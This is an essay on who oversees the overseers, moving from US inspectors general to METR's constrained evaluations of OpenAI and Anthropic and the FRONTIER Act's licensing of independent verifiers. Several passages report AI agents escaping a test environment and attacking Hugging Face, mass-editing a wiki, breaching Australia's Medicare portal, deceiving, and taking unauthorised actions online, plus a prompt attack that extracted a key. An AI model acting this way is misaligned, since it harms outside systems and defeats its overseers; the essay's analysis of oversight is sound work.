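In the autumn of 2025, the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports and oversees the inspectors general. For more than a month, the council's public library of reports, many offices' websites, and some public portals for reporting fraud were offline. Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump had removed as the Interior Department's inspector general, told CBS News that individual offices would be isolated without the council. The administration released money in November. By the summer of 2026, a bill to abolish the council was moving through the House.

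Vacancies have remained high in 2025 and 2026, partly because nominations and confirmations have been slow. An acting inspector general who wants the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the people who can award it. Some inspectors general respond that acting ones have the same legal powers and are usually career staff who value independence. That may be true, but those powers are less useful if using them is risky. The acting inspector general at the Education Department, René Rocque, met the education secretary in May 2025 about "unreasonable denials and delays" in getting information, and the administration replaced her shortly afterwards.

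The legal right to records has not always been enough either. The Department of Homeland Security delayed or refused its inspector general's requests more than 20 times in six months of 2025, sometimes citing "management preference". Both inspectors general did report the obstruction publicly. A reader of the Education Department report can therefore see that its findings may be incomplete, which would be much harder if the report had left out the obstruction.

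### Hindsight and timidity

Inspectors general also have a weakness that better funding wouldn't cure. They usually judge decisions already knowing how they turned out. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 detailed complaints, of which 20 concern real frauds, and can investigate only 100. An inspector general who starts from a fraud that the agency missed will find a correct complaint that staff ignored. Staff also set aside at least 880 complaints that were wrong, but nobody writes a report about those.

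A fair reviewer should therefore ask what staff knew at the time and how much work another check would have taken. The Madoff findings easily meet this standard. The SEC had already decided five times to look at him, and its staff held replies that cast doubt on his trading. One call to the clearing house might have ended the fraud. For the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), Kotz also hired outside experts from FTI Consulting to assess whether the examinations had been adequate. In less obvious cases, an inspector general could reduce hindsight bias by also reopening a random sample of complaints that staff had closed.

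Fear of a critical report could also make officials timid. But Leaver's model suggests that only reports of overreach should make them timid, and that reports on missed frauds and failed banks should make inaction riskier. The SEC offices in Blann and White's study became more active after a misconduct scandal was exposed, but such a scandal is a poor test of how staff respond to criticism of their decisions.

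Checking mainly for compliance may make officials more timid. The Congressional Research Service describes complaints that inspectors general pay too much attention to whether staff followed the rules and too little to whether a programme worked. Officials can protect themselves from such a review by completing every required step, even when the steps are badly designed. The FSA's report on RBS and the FAA's draft review of MCAS also focused too much on compliance and too little on results. Some inspectors general do examine results. In 2018 the Labor Department's inspector general found that Job Corps, a training programme, could not show that it had helped people into suitable jobs.

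By 2026 the inspectors general's staff also showed signs of timidity. One senior official told NOTUS that acting career officials were "scared to death to do anything". The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025) observed that few inspectors general had published investigations into alleged illegality or self-dealing during the administration's first nine months, and suggested that fear of retribution might be one reason. Nine months is a short time for a major investigation, and the Madoff report took almost that long. But an inspector general who expects to lose the job over a harsh report has much the same reason to stay quiet as the agency does.

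### An outside audit of the Pentagon's AI office

The GAO avoids some of these problems because it belongs to Congress. The president cannot remove its head, who serves a 15-year term. That protection matters at the Pentagon, whose inspector general, Robert Storch, was one of the eight who sued over their removal.

In October 2026 the GAO reported on the Pentagon office that has been in charge of overseeing the military's responsible use of AI since 2022. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. An office with seven empty posts may report few problems because it has too few people to look for them, so a clean record is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. The staffing shortage doesn't show that the military has misused AI or that the office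 has hidden anything.

The GAO also needs agencies' cooperation, and one of its employees told NOTUS that the GAO had not started a couple of reviews in 2025 because they "were not going to go anywhere". Its staffing figure for the Pentagon office was eight months old when the report came out, and the office may have hired more people since.

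## AI evaluators who depend on a company's permission

The GAO has a legal right to the Pentagon's records, though it sometimes has to wait for them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has no such right over the companies it examines. It tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviews what frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general models) say about the risks. METR gets inside access only when a company grants it, and a company that dislikes the result can choose not to invite METR back.

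In 2026 METR depended on company permission for its work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and at Anthropic, which makes Claude. It published the main terms along with its findings, so outsiders can judge how much the terms mattered.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

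Whatever the law required OpenAI to report about the attack, the company chose its own outside investigators. It invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The team had six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the seven questions they would answer. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's own investigation of the attack and planned fixes.

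METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. The credits did not enrich METR the way a fee enriches an audit firm, but it could hardly have done the work without them, because it used AI to read much of about 1,300 very long transcripts. It mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that one AI-written summary understated an agent's deceptive behaviour.

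OpenAI also had the right to redact any non-public information from the report before publication, except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report to OpenAI had quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased others in curly brackets. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

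The limits on time and data affected what the team found. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited the team back after their first report raised questions about the data, and again after their second noted that the transcripts were incomplete. On the last visit, the investigators learned that they had mistaken an agent's name in the agents' messages for a phase of a project. OpenAI deserves credit for both invitations, but it was free not to make them, and without them METR might have published the mistake.

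Extra visits could not fix the narrow scope of METR's work. Nobody asked METR to judge how OpenAI had monitored its agents, just as nobody had asked the FSA's lawyers to judge the supervisors when the FSA investigated RBS. OpenAI covered that subject in its own report, where it conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". METR did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

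*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers later found OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which its agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. This is another reason to worry about the inquiry's scope, since an inquiry confined to the Hugging Face attack was unlikely to uncover the earlier episode.

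### What METR admitted about its own report

METR wrote in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from sharing information about serious incidents. The investigators knew that their report might make developers less willing to bring in outsiders next time. METR said these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but that it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions about the questions in scope. Few of the overseers in banking or aviation have made a comparable disclosure.

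The footnote describes almost exactly the pressure in Leaver's model. OpenAI read the draft and could object to anything it found too harsh, but hardly anyone outside could see the draft and object that a passage was too mild. METR also disclosed that it had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. All of those changes may have been improvements. But a report can understate a failure through emphasis and tone even when every sentence is true, so METR's assurance about its substantive claims does not fully rule out understatement.

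METR did not say which judgement calls it meant. It could have given an example, such as a passage it shortened or a comparison it dropped, without revealing OpenAI's secrets. Readers know that the concern about future access had some effect, but not whether it was trivial.

Critics thought the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. They pointed out that METR could not query the internal model responsible for most of the attack, although OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too. METR was also not asked whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The harshest critics argued that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could edit it and had chosen its subject, and the people who wrote it hoped to be invited back. Some of them wanted an investigator with powers like the NTSB's.

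METR answered much of this in advance. It wrote that OpenAI had brought it in while the company's own investigation was still running, had answered its questions openly and had shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation of such incidents. This defence is strong, because the alternative in August 2026 was probably OpenAI's report alone. That report was 37 pages long, less than half the length of METR's, and according to Forlini it contained none of the agents' messages.

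But the terms also set a precedent. The next company with a serious incident can point to OpenAI and propose six days, a list of questions and a redaction right. If METR accepts, it learns something and the company can say that it called in outside investigators, but if it refuses, the public may learn less. An evaluator in that position has little power to ask for more, at least until the law or public opinion makes it hard for a company to have no inquiry at all.

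### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models and has asked METR to review parts of them. METR (2026) found in May that a section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about catastrophic risk from AI that automates AI research. METR then wrote an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It published both reviews, each with an appendix on the process and the differences between them. The PCAOB's inspection reports, by contrast, go through a confidential round of objections, and the public sees only the final version.

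Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August, raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR reviewed two sections of the report, under different terms.

The October review was the lighter of the two. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models could not yet do enough harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic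 had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review but did not, and it made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that they made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback without altering any conclusion. That is good evidence that Anthropic tolerated criticism in this instance. Veto power still makes a series of published reviews harder to interpret, because readers might not hear about a review the company blocked.

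METR had far more access for the November work. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to nearly 140 working days, compared with at most 18 on site at OpenAI. METR again took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

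The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version omitted this uncertainty. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

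The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. But "not yet" suggests that the company is still some way from a threshold, while according to the private report it might already have crossed it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had passed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

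METR published its own estimate the same day, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. One index of test scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, as Bot Mutiny explains. Test scores alone therefore left the rate fairly uncertain, and METR also relied on what it had seen inside the company.

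Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR disclosed the redactions at the top of the page and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

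METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR had run earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, on terms that were different again.

| Work in 2026 | What the company could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February–March | Withdraw from the exercise, or redact | Companies had removed nothing important, except where noted |
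| Hugging Face inquiry, August | Redact non-public information, but not the general terms | The same, with paraphrased quotations marked |
| Review of Anthropic on misalignment, October | Veto the whole review, or redact any part | Anthropic had redacted nothing; METR had made minor changes |
| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, November | Redact non-public information | Anthropic had removed most of the most informative evidence |

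By November METR had negotiated a right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. This gives the company more reason to avoid redactions, because everyone learns about them. It also protects METR from the suspicion it would face if it said nothing. Without the notice, a reader of the November assessment would not have known how limited the public evidence was.

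Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight. If the hidden evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could accelerate the race that worries METR. But the same secrets are worth a great deal of money, and outsiders can't tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or for commercial advantage.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had made a more general argument for openness in September, writing in a personal capacity. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that the field has no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report test scores, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on the tests. AI evaluators have to exercise judgement, unlike accountants, who can check a company's books against an agreed standard.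 Cotra worried that the field can't develop standards if it has to rely on judgements that nobody else can examine.

In the November assessment, for example, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but they couldn't see it. METR was honest in telling them that something important was missing, but they still couldn't check the conclusion.

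### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September, between the August report and these reviews, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its competitors. Nolan reported that the evaluators would see what Anthropic's own risk teams see and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

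Amodei's reason was that although Anthropic's reports already run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). An evaluator who can walk around the company and ask questions may find what Anthropic left out.

The right to publish had an exception for security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, which Anthropic would still be able to redact. It could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, as saying that a company that reserves such a right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle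 University, predicted that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

The November assessment was an early test of that prediction, and the result partly supported Edwards. Anthropic let METR publish the unwelcome conclusion that its August report had probably been too reassuring, so Chiodo's verdict was too sweeping. But the "proprietary" exception turned out to cover most of the best evidence, which leaves evaluators free to publish their opinions but much less free to support them.

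Chiodo and Edwards also warned that the evaluators would come to identify with the company. Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and end up among people who are "almost your friends". Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This can happen without anyone offering a bribe or a job. Participants in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment had no friends in the company, but they became biased just by playing a role.

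*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if its staff had to meet the independence rules for accountants, which treat having lived with or dated the people they audit as a conflict. However, AI safety is a small field, and the people best able to judge a frontier developer's work have often trained, worked or lived alongside those who do it. Excluding them all could leave evaluators who are independent but easy to fool.

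Keeping evaluators at a distance also makes their work harder. At Washington Mutual, the OTS kept the FDIC's examiners away from the loan files, and the examiners struggled to prove what they suspected. Chiodo himself insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and said that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none. So the company's staff are both the best source of information for embedded evaluators and the main threat to their independence.

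Amodei compared his plan to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges objected that a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. The difference is large, although the Fed's examiners had all the legal authority they needed at Silicon Valley Bank and still failed to get its problems fixed. METR lacks even that authority. Gyges also thought METR was too small for the job. METR's team at Anthropic in the autumn was about half the size of the FSA's team for RBS at its weakest, though METR had a narrower task.

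Anthropic tried to answer some of these objections in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), which said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the equity condition more easily than the operational one, since its work requires Anthropic's data, staff time and free model use. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture, and was talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face. Having several evaluators would make Anthropic less dependent on one group's friendships and blind spots, but it would also make each evaluator easier to replace.

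*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation. If companies had a legal duty to admit evaluators, METR could publish a harsh report without risking its next invitation. Its evaluators might still go easy on company staff they socialize with.

### METR's account of its own failures

METR asks companies to be open about their incidents, and in August 2026 it reported two of its own. In one, a METR researcher had put an AI-built application on the internet in March (METR, 2026). A flaw in the application silently switched off the login check. An attacker then got an AI agent running there to reveal a key to a developer's public models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

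METR gave several reasons for missing this. The developer had given it the credits for free, so no bill arrived and the key had no spending limit. Its staff were used to high usage and strange error messages, and the dashboard did not show everyone the requests that might have raised suspicion. The free credits had weakened METR's security, and they also raise a question about its independence.

In May hackers began probing METR's systems, apparently seeking access to advanced models. At about the same time, METR accidentally left a way into a database of its evaluation results open. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but it contained some data from models that companies had shared in confidence. An outside security researcher found the flaw and told METR, which fixed it and paid a reward. METR believes the attackers never discovered it. METR also disclosed in a footnote that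 staff had taken the faulty service offline during the attack and restored it a few days later without spotting the bug, an awkward detail it could have left out with few readers noticing.

Failures that happen to do no harm are the most tempting to hide. METR published what it called "near-misses" even though it believed no sensitive information had leaked. Hiding them would have carried some risk, because METR had told the company whose credits the attacker used, and the security researcher knew about the second flaw. METR published its account about five months after the theft, after several AI companies had seen it and obtained minor wording changes.

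Other evaluators had trouble that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described three incidents in which the company's models had broken into real computer systems after a mistake in setting up an outside evaluation environment. It also mentioned a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic planned to have METR review the incidents, so one evaluator would be judging the work of others.

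METR's disclosures were about its security, and admitting that it had misjudged a model would be harder. In August, it said a first scan had found no evidence that agents hacked outsiders during its own evaluations, and it promised a fuller account. It has at least warned readers that its reviews of companies could miss risks, writing in October that it was not confident its methods would detect a higher level of risk at Anthropic if there were one.

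## What AI laws and bills require overseers to reveal

METR published its security failures voluntarily. AI safety laws so far mostly bind developers, which must report certain accidents to an official by a deadline. The official has far fewer duties and could often read a report, do nothing and never have to explain why. An overseer's failure is more likely to come out if someone else also sees the report or has to check what the overseer did with it.

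### State and European incident rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot request these reports, because the law exempts them from California's public records act. Every year from 2027, the office must send the governor and legislature an anonymized, aggregated summary of the incidents. The summary need not show how quickly the office responded to them, and nobody has to review how the office handled a report.

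Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sends the reports to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor might notice an incident that a company should have reported, but the audits don't examine state officials.

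The European Union also requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, as Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) points out. The reports go mainly to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines that vary with the harm, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Unusually, the EU's AI Act also requires the Commission to evaluate how well the AI Office works and report to the European Parliament and national governments by August 2028. But the Commission will be judging its own office, and the Act directs it to focus on the office's powers and resources rather than on particular failures.

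California officials said that the summer 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's reporting threshold. That is a reasonable reading of SB 53. Under the law, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm generally counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This high threshold spares a small office from handling many trivial reports, but it also means that California's annual count can leave out one of the year's most alarming AI incidents even if everyone follows the rules.

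In the second incident, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government heard about it only in September. The prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Even if SB 53 had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it to California officials, who would have had no duty to tell the Australian government. The law's reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its agents badly can report very late and still comply.

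### What the FRONTIER Act would change

On 23 July 2026, three days after OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the commerce secretary, and require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours.

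The bill defines such an incident much as California does but drops the requirement of death or bodily injury, so any "loss of control" of a frontier model would count. The bill does not define "loss of control", but agents that escape from a test and attack another company seem a clear example. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack by 23 July.

Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, alluded to the escape as "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). But her bill would allow such incidents to stay largely confidential. Developers would report incidents in confidence, and only staff with a specific need could read the reports. The Under Secretary would give Congress and the president anonymised totals once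 a year, starting in 2028. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive the incident reports, which would make it harder for the Under Secretary to ignore a report without anyone noticing.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. The IVO would judge whether the company's plans and practices kept catastrophic risk acceptably low. Unlike METR, it would have a legal right to see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems.

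| Document | Author | Recipients | What the public must get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report, within 72 hours | Developer | Under Secretary; state attorneys general who opt in | Nothing |
| Regular assessment, at least every six months | IVO | Under Secretary and developer at the same time; state attorneys general who opt in | A summary and a redacted copy |
| Supplemental report, when an earlier finding no longer holds | IVO | The same | Nothing |
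| Annual incident totals | Under Secretary | Congress and the president | Nothing |
| Annual report on the market for IVOs | GAO | Two congressional committees | Nothing, though the GAO usually publishes its reports |

Sending each assessment to the government and the developer at the same time would stop a company from withholding a finished report. The IVO's lead assessor would also have to certify that the report omitted nothing material. But the bill does not forbid an IVO from showing the developer a draft first. The developer could then influence the report's emphasis and tone, as OpenAI did with METR's Hugging Face report, before the Under Secretary saw it.

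### Rewards for an early warning

If an IVO determined that a favourable finding on a developer's safeguards was no longer valid because of new information, new capabilities or changes to a model, it would have to send a supplemental report within seven days rather than wait six months. The developer would then have a week to describe its response, and the IVO another week to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate.

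The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified failed to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the defect and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the developer had not made the fix.

Suppose an IVO warns in March that a developer monitors its agents too loosely. The developer does nothing, and in August the agents escape and cause serious damage. The IVO would keep its licence because of the March report, but would have lost it if the report had been more flattering. In Leaver's model, regulators are too generous because only their tough decisions can later count against them. The FRONTIER Act would make an IVO's generous assessments count against it too.

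It might push some IVOs to list too many possible defects. An IVO that listed 80 would be more likely to have flagged the one that mattered than an IVO that listed five, but its report would be less useful for deciding what to fix first. Developers would have reason to resist long lists, because they would have to respond to every recommendation in writing.

### When the mistake is the IVO's own

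The exception works much less well if the IVO discovers that it was wrong from the beginning. An IVO might approve a developer's safeguards in March and realise in June that it had misread the test data. Even if it filed a supplemental report within seven days and the developer promptly made the fix it recommended, the model would still have "failed to achieve" the acceptable level since March. The IVO could not blame the developer for ignoring a recommendation that the IVO had not yet made. It also could not show, as the exception requires, that the failure had nothing to do with a deficiency in its own assessment. On a plain reading, the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence.

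The IVO could avoid this by describing the June discovery as a change in the model. If a new capability had made the safeguards inadequate, the March approval would have been right when the IVO gave it. The supplemental report must describe the information that triggered it, but need not explain why the earlier finding was wrong or whether the IVO could have known better. Such an understatement would be hard to detect without reading the IVO's files.

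The inequality from the first section shows how strongly this wording affects an IVO's incentive to hide a mistake. Suppose a licence is worth 10 to an IVO, and exposure of a cover-up would add a loss of 2 in legal trouble. If an honest correction also means losing the licence, the IVO does better by hiding the mistake whenever the chance of discovery is below 10/12, or 83%. If the rules instead protect prompt corrections, owning up might mean a loss of only 1 in embarrassment. A failed cover-up would still mean a loss of 12, so the IVO does better by hiding the mistake only when the chance of discovery is below 1/12, or 8%. The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two cases would be large under most plausible ones. The Under Secretary would write the detailed licensing rules and might be able to add this protection, though the bill gives little room to excuse an IVO whose own assessment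 was deficient.

The penalty could also make people reluctant to call an event a failure at all. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a judgement about odds, so even after a disaster an IVO could argue that the risk had been worth taking and the outcome was bad luck. Sometimes this would be true, but the developer would have every reason to agree even when it wasn't. So would the Under Secretary, who must find every element of an IVO's plan adequate before licensing the IVO.

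A shortage of IVOs would add to the Under Secretary's reluctance. If only three organisations held licences and one lost its licence, its clients would have to turn to the other two, which might not have capacity for them. Regulators have faced a similar problem in accounting since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 and left four large audit firms. A smaller penalty might deter bad work better than revocation if the Under Secretary were more willing to impose it, but the bill provides fines only for developers, not for IVOs.

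The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This is in effect a power to carry out back-checks and potentially one of the most useful provisions in the bill, but using it is optional. The Under Secretary would not have to pick cases at random, use a different IVO for the second assessment or publish how often the two results differed.

### Who chooses and pays the IVO

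The developer would choose its IVO. The bill requires it to "retain" one, which would ordinarily mean paying it too. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, describes the choice as the developer's. For compliance audits, the bill bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the result. It contains neither ban for IVOs, but the Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for them and could include both.

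Even with those bans, a developer could replace a strict IVO with a more lenient one without giving a reason, and the bill does not limit how long an IVO may keep the same client. King argues that competition will reward quality, because developers will avoid an IVO that is known for delays or poor work, or that costs more than its rivals. But competition on price can also lower quality. In Gujarat, plants that chose their own auditors paid too little for a proper audit and got unreliable reports.

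The threat of losing a licence is the main difference. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for letting the government revoke a licence when an IVO's work "does not hold up in the field". Gujarat's auditors could lose their certificates too, but the threat had little effect until back-checks made them likely to be caught.

### Immunity, redactions and public records

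The FRONTIER Act would make a licensed IVO immune from claims over catastrophic harm from any model it assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately concealed the danger.

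There is a good case for some immunity. A small consultancy could not insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, and without protection few competent organisations might apply for a licence. Immunity also makes it less risky to admit a mistake, because a candid report would not give plaintiffs evidence to use against the IVO. But outsiders sometimes obtain internal files through lawsuits, so immunity also makes a hidden mistake less likely to surface. The bill does not make immunity depend on candour. An IVO that missed the seven-day deadline might lose its licence later, but it would keep its immunity for the period when it was licensed.

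The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of each regular assessment, and could remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risk, public safety, national security or personal privacy. It would have to describe and justify each removal. These limits on redaction are stricter than the terms METR accepted from OpenAI, which covered any non-public information. But "trade secrets" could still cover much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from METR's November assessment.

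The Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to rule on it and could read the full text. A developer that redacted too much could be fined up to $1 million a day. Journalists, researchers and the IVO that wrote the report could not start a review. Unlike METR, the IVO would also have no express right to tell readers that a redaction had removed something important to its conclusions. If the hidden passage showed that the Under Secretary's staff had overlooked a warning, the Under Secretary would share the developer's interest in keeping it hidden.

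Supplemental reports would get even less exposure, because the publication duty covers only regular assessments. If a developer published a favourable assessment in January and the IVO withdrew its approval in February, the assessment could stay uncorrected on the developer's website until the next one came out, possibly in August.

Nobody could obtain the February report through a freedom of information request either, because the bill exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that reach the Under Secretary under its verification rules. The exemption does not expressly cover the Under Secretary's own licensing records, but agencies can already withhold most internal deliberations. That protection does not cover material loss reviews.

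### Who would examine the Under Secretary

The bill would require the Under Secretary to write several reports, but none is a post-mortem. The annual totals would cover incidents at developers. Every two years, the Under Secretary would have to publish the result of a review of whether the bill still applied to the right companies and models. The GAO would report each year on the market for IVOs and their independence from the AI industry, but the bill does not require it to assess the Under Secretary.

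The gap is widest when the government receives a warning and does nothing. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could order the developer to suspend work on the model. The secretary would report to Congress twice a year on the orders issued, renewed or withdrawn, but the bill does not require the secretary to list the referrals that led to no order. If the secretary dismissed a warning that later proved right, Congress might have to learn of it from the IVO or a leak.

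The Commerce Department's inspector general could investigate a federal failure, or Congress could ask the GAO to. Some state attorneys general would have copies of the IVO's reports and might have political reasons to draw attention to the failure, although only the Under Secretary and the US attorney general would be guaranteed access to the unredacted versions. But the inspector general, the GAO and the states wouldn't have to act, and the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent of the material loss review, even for a disaster that killed thousands of people.

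The bill would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The sponsors reasonably want to spare companies conflicting rules, but a single federal office would have fewer other regulators with the power to contradict it. At Washington Mutual, for example, the FDIC saw risks that the bank's main supervisor played down.

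### Reactions and progress in Congress

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, the Great American AI Act. One safety group said the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against its limits on state laws. The sponsors narrowed those limits and cut most of the rest of the draft, which won over some critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", but King quotes him calling the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

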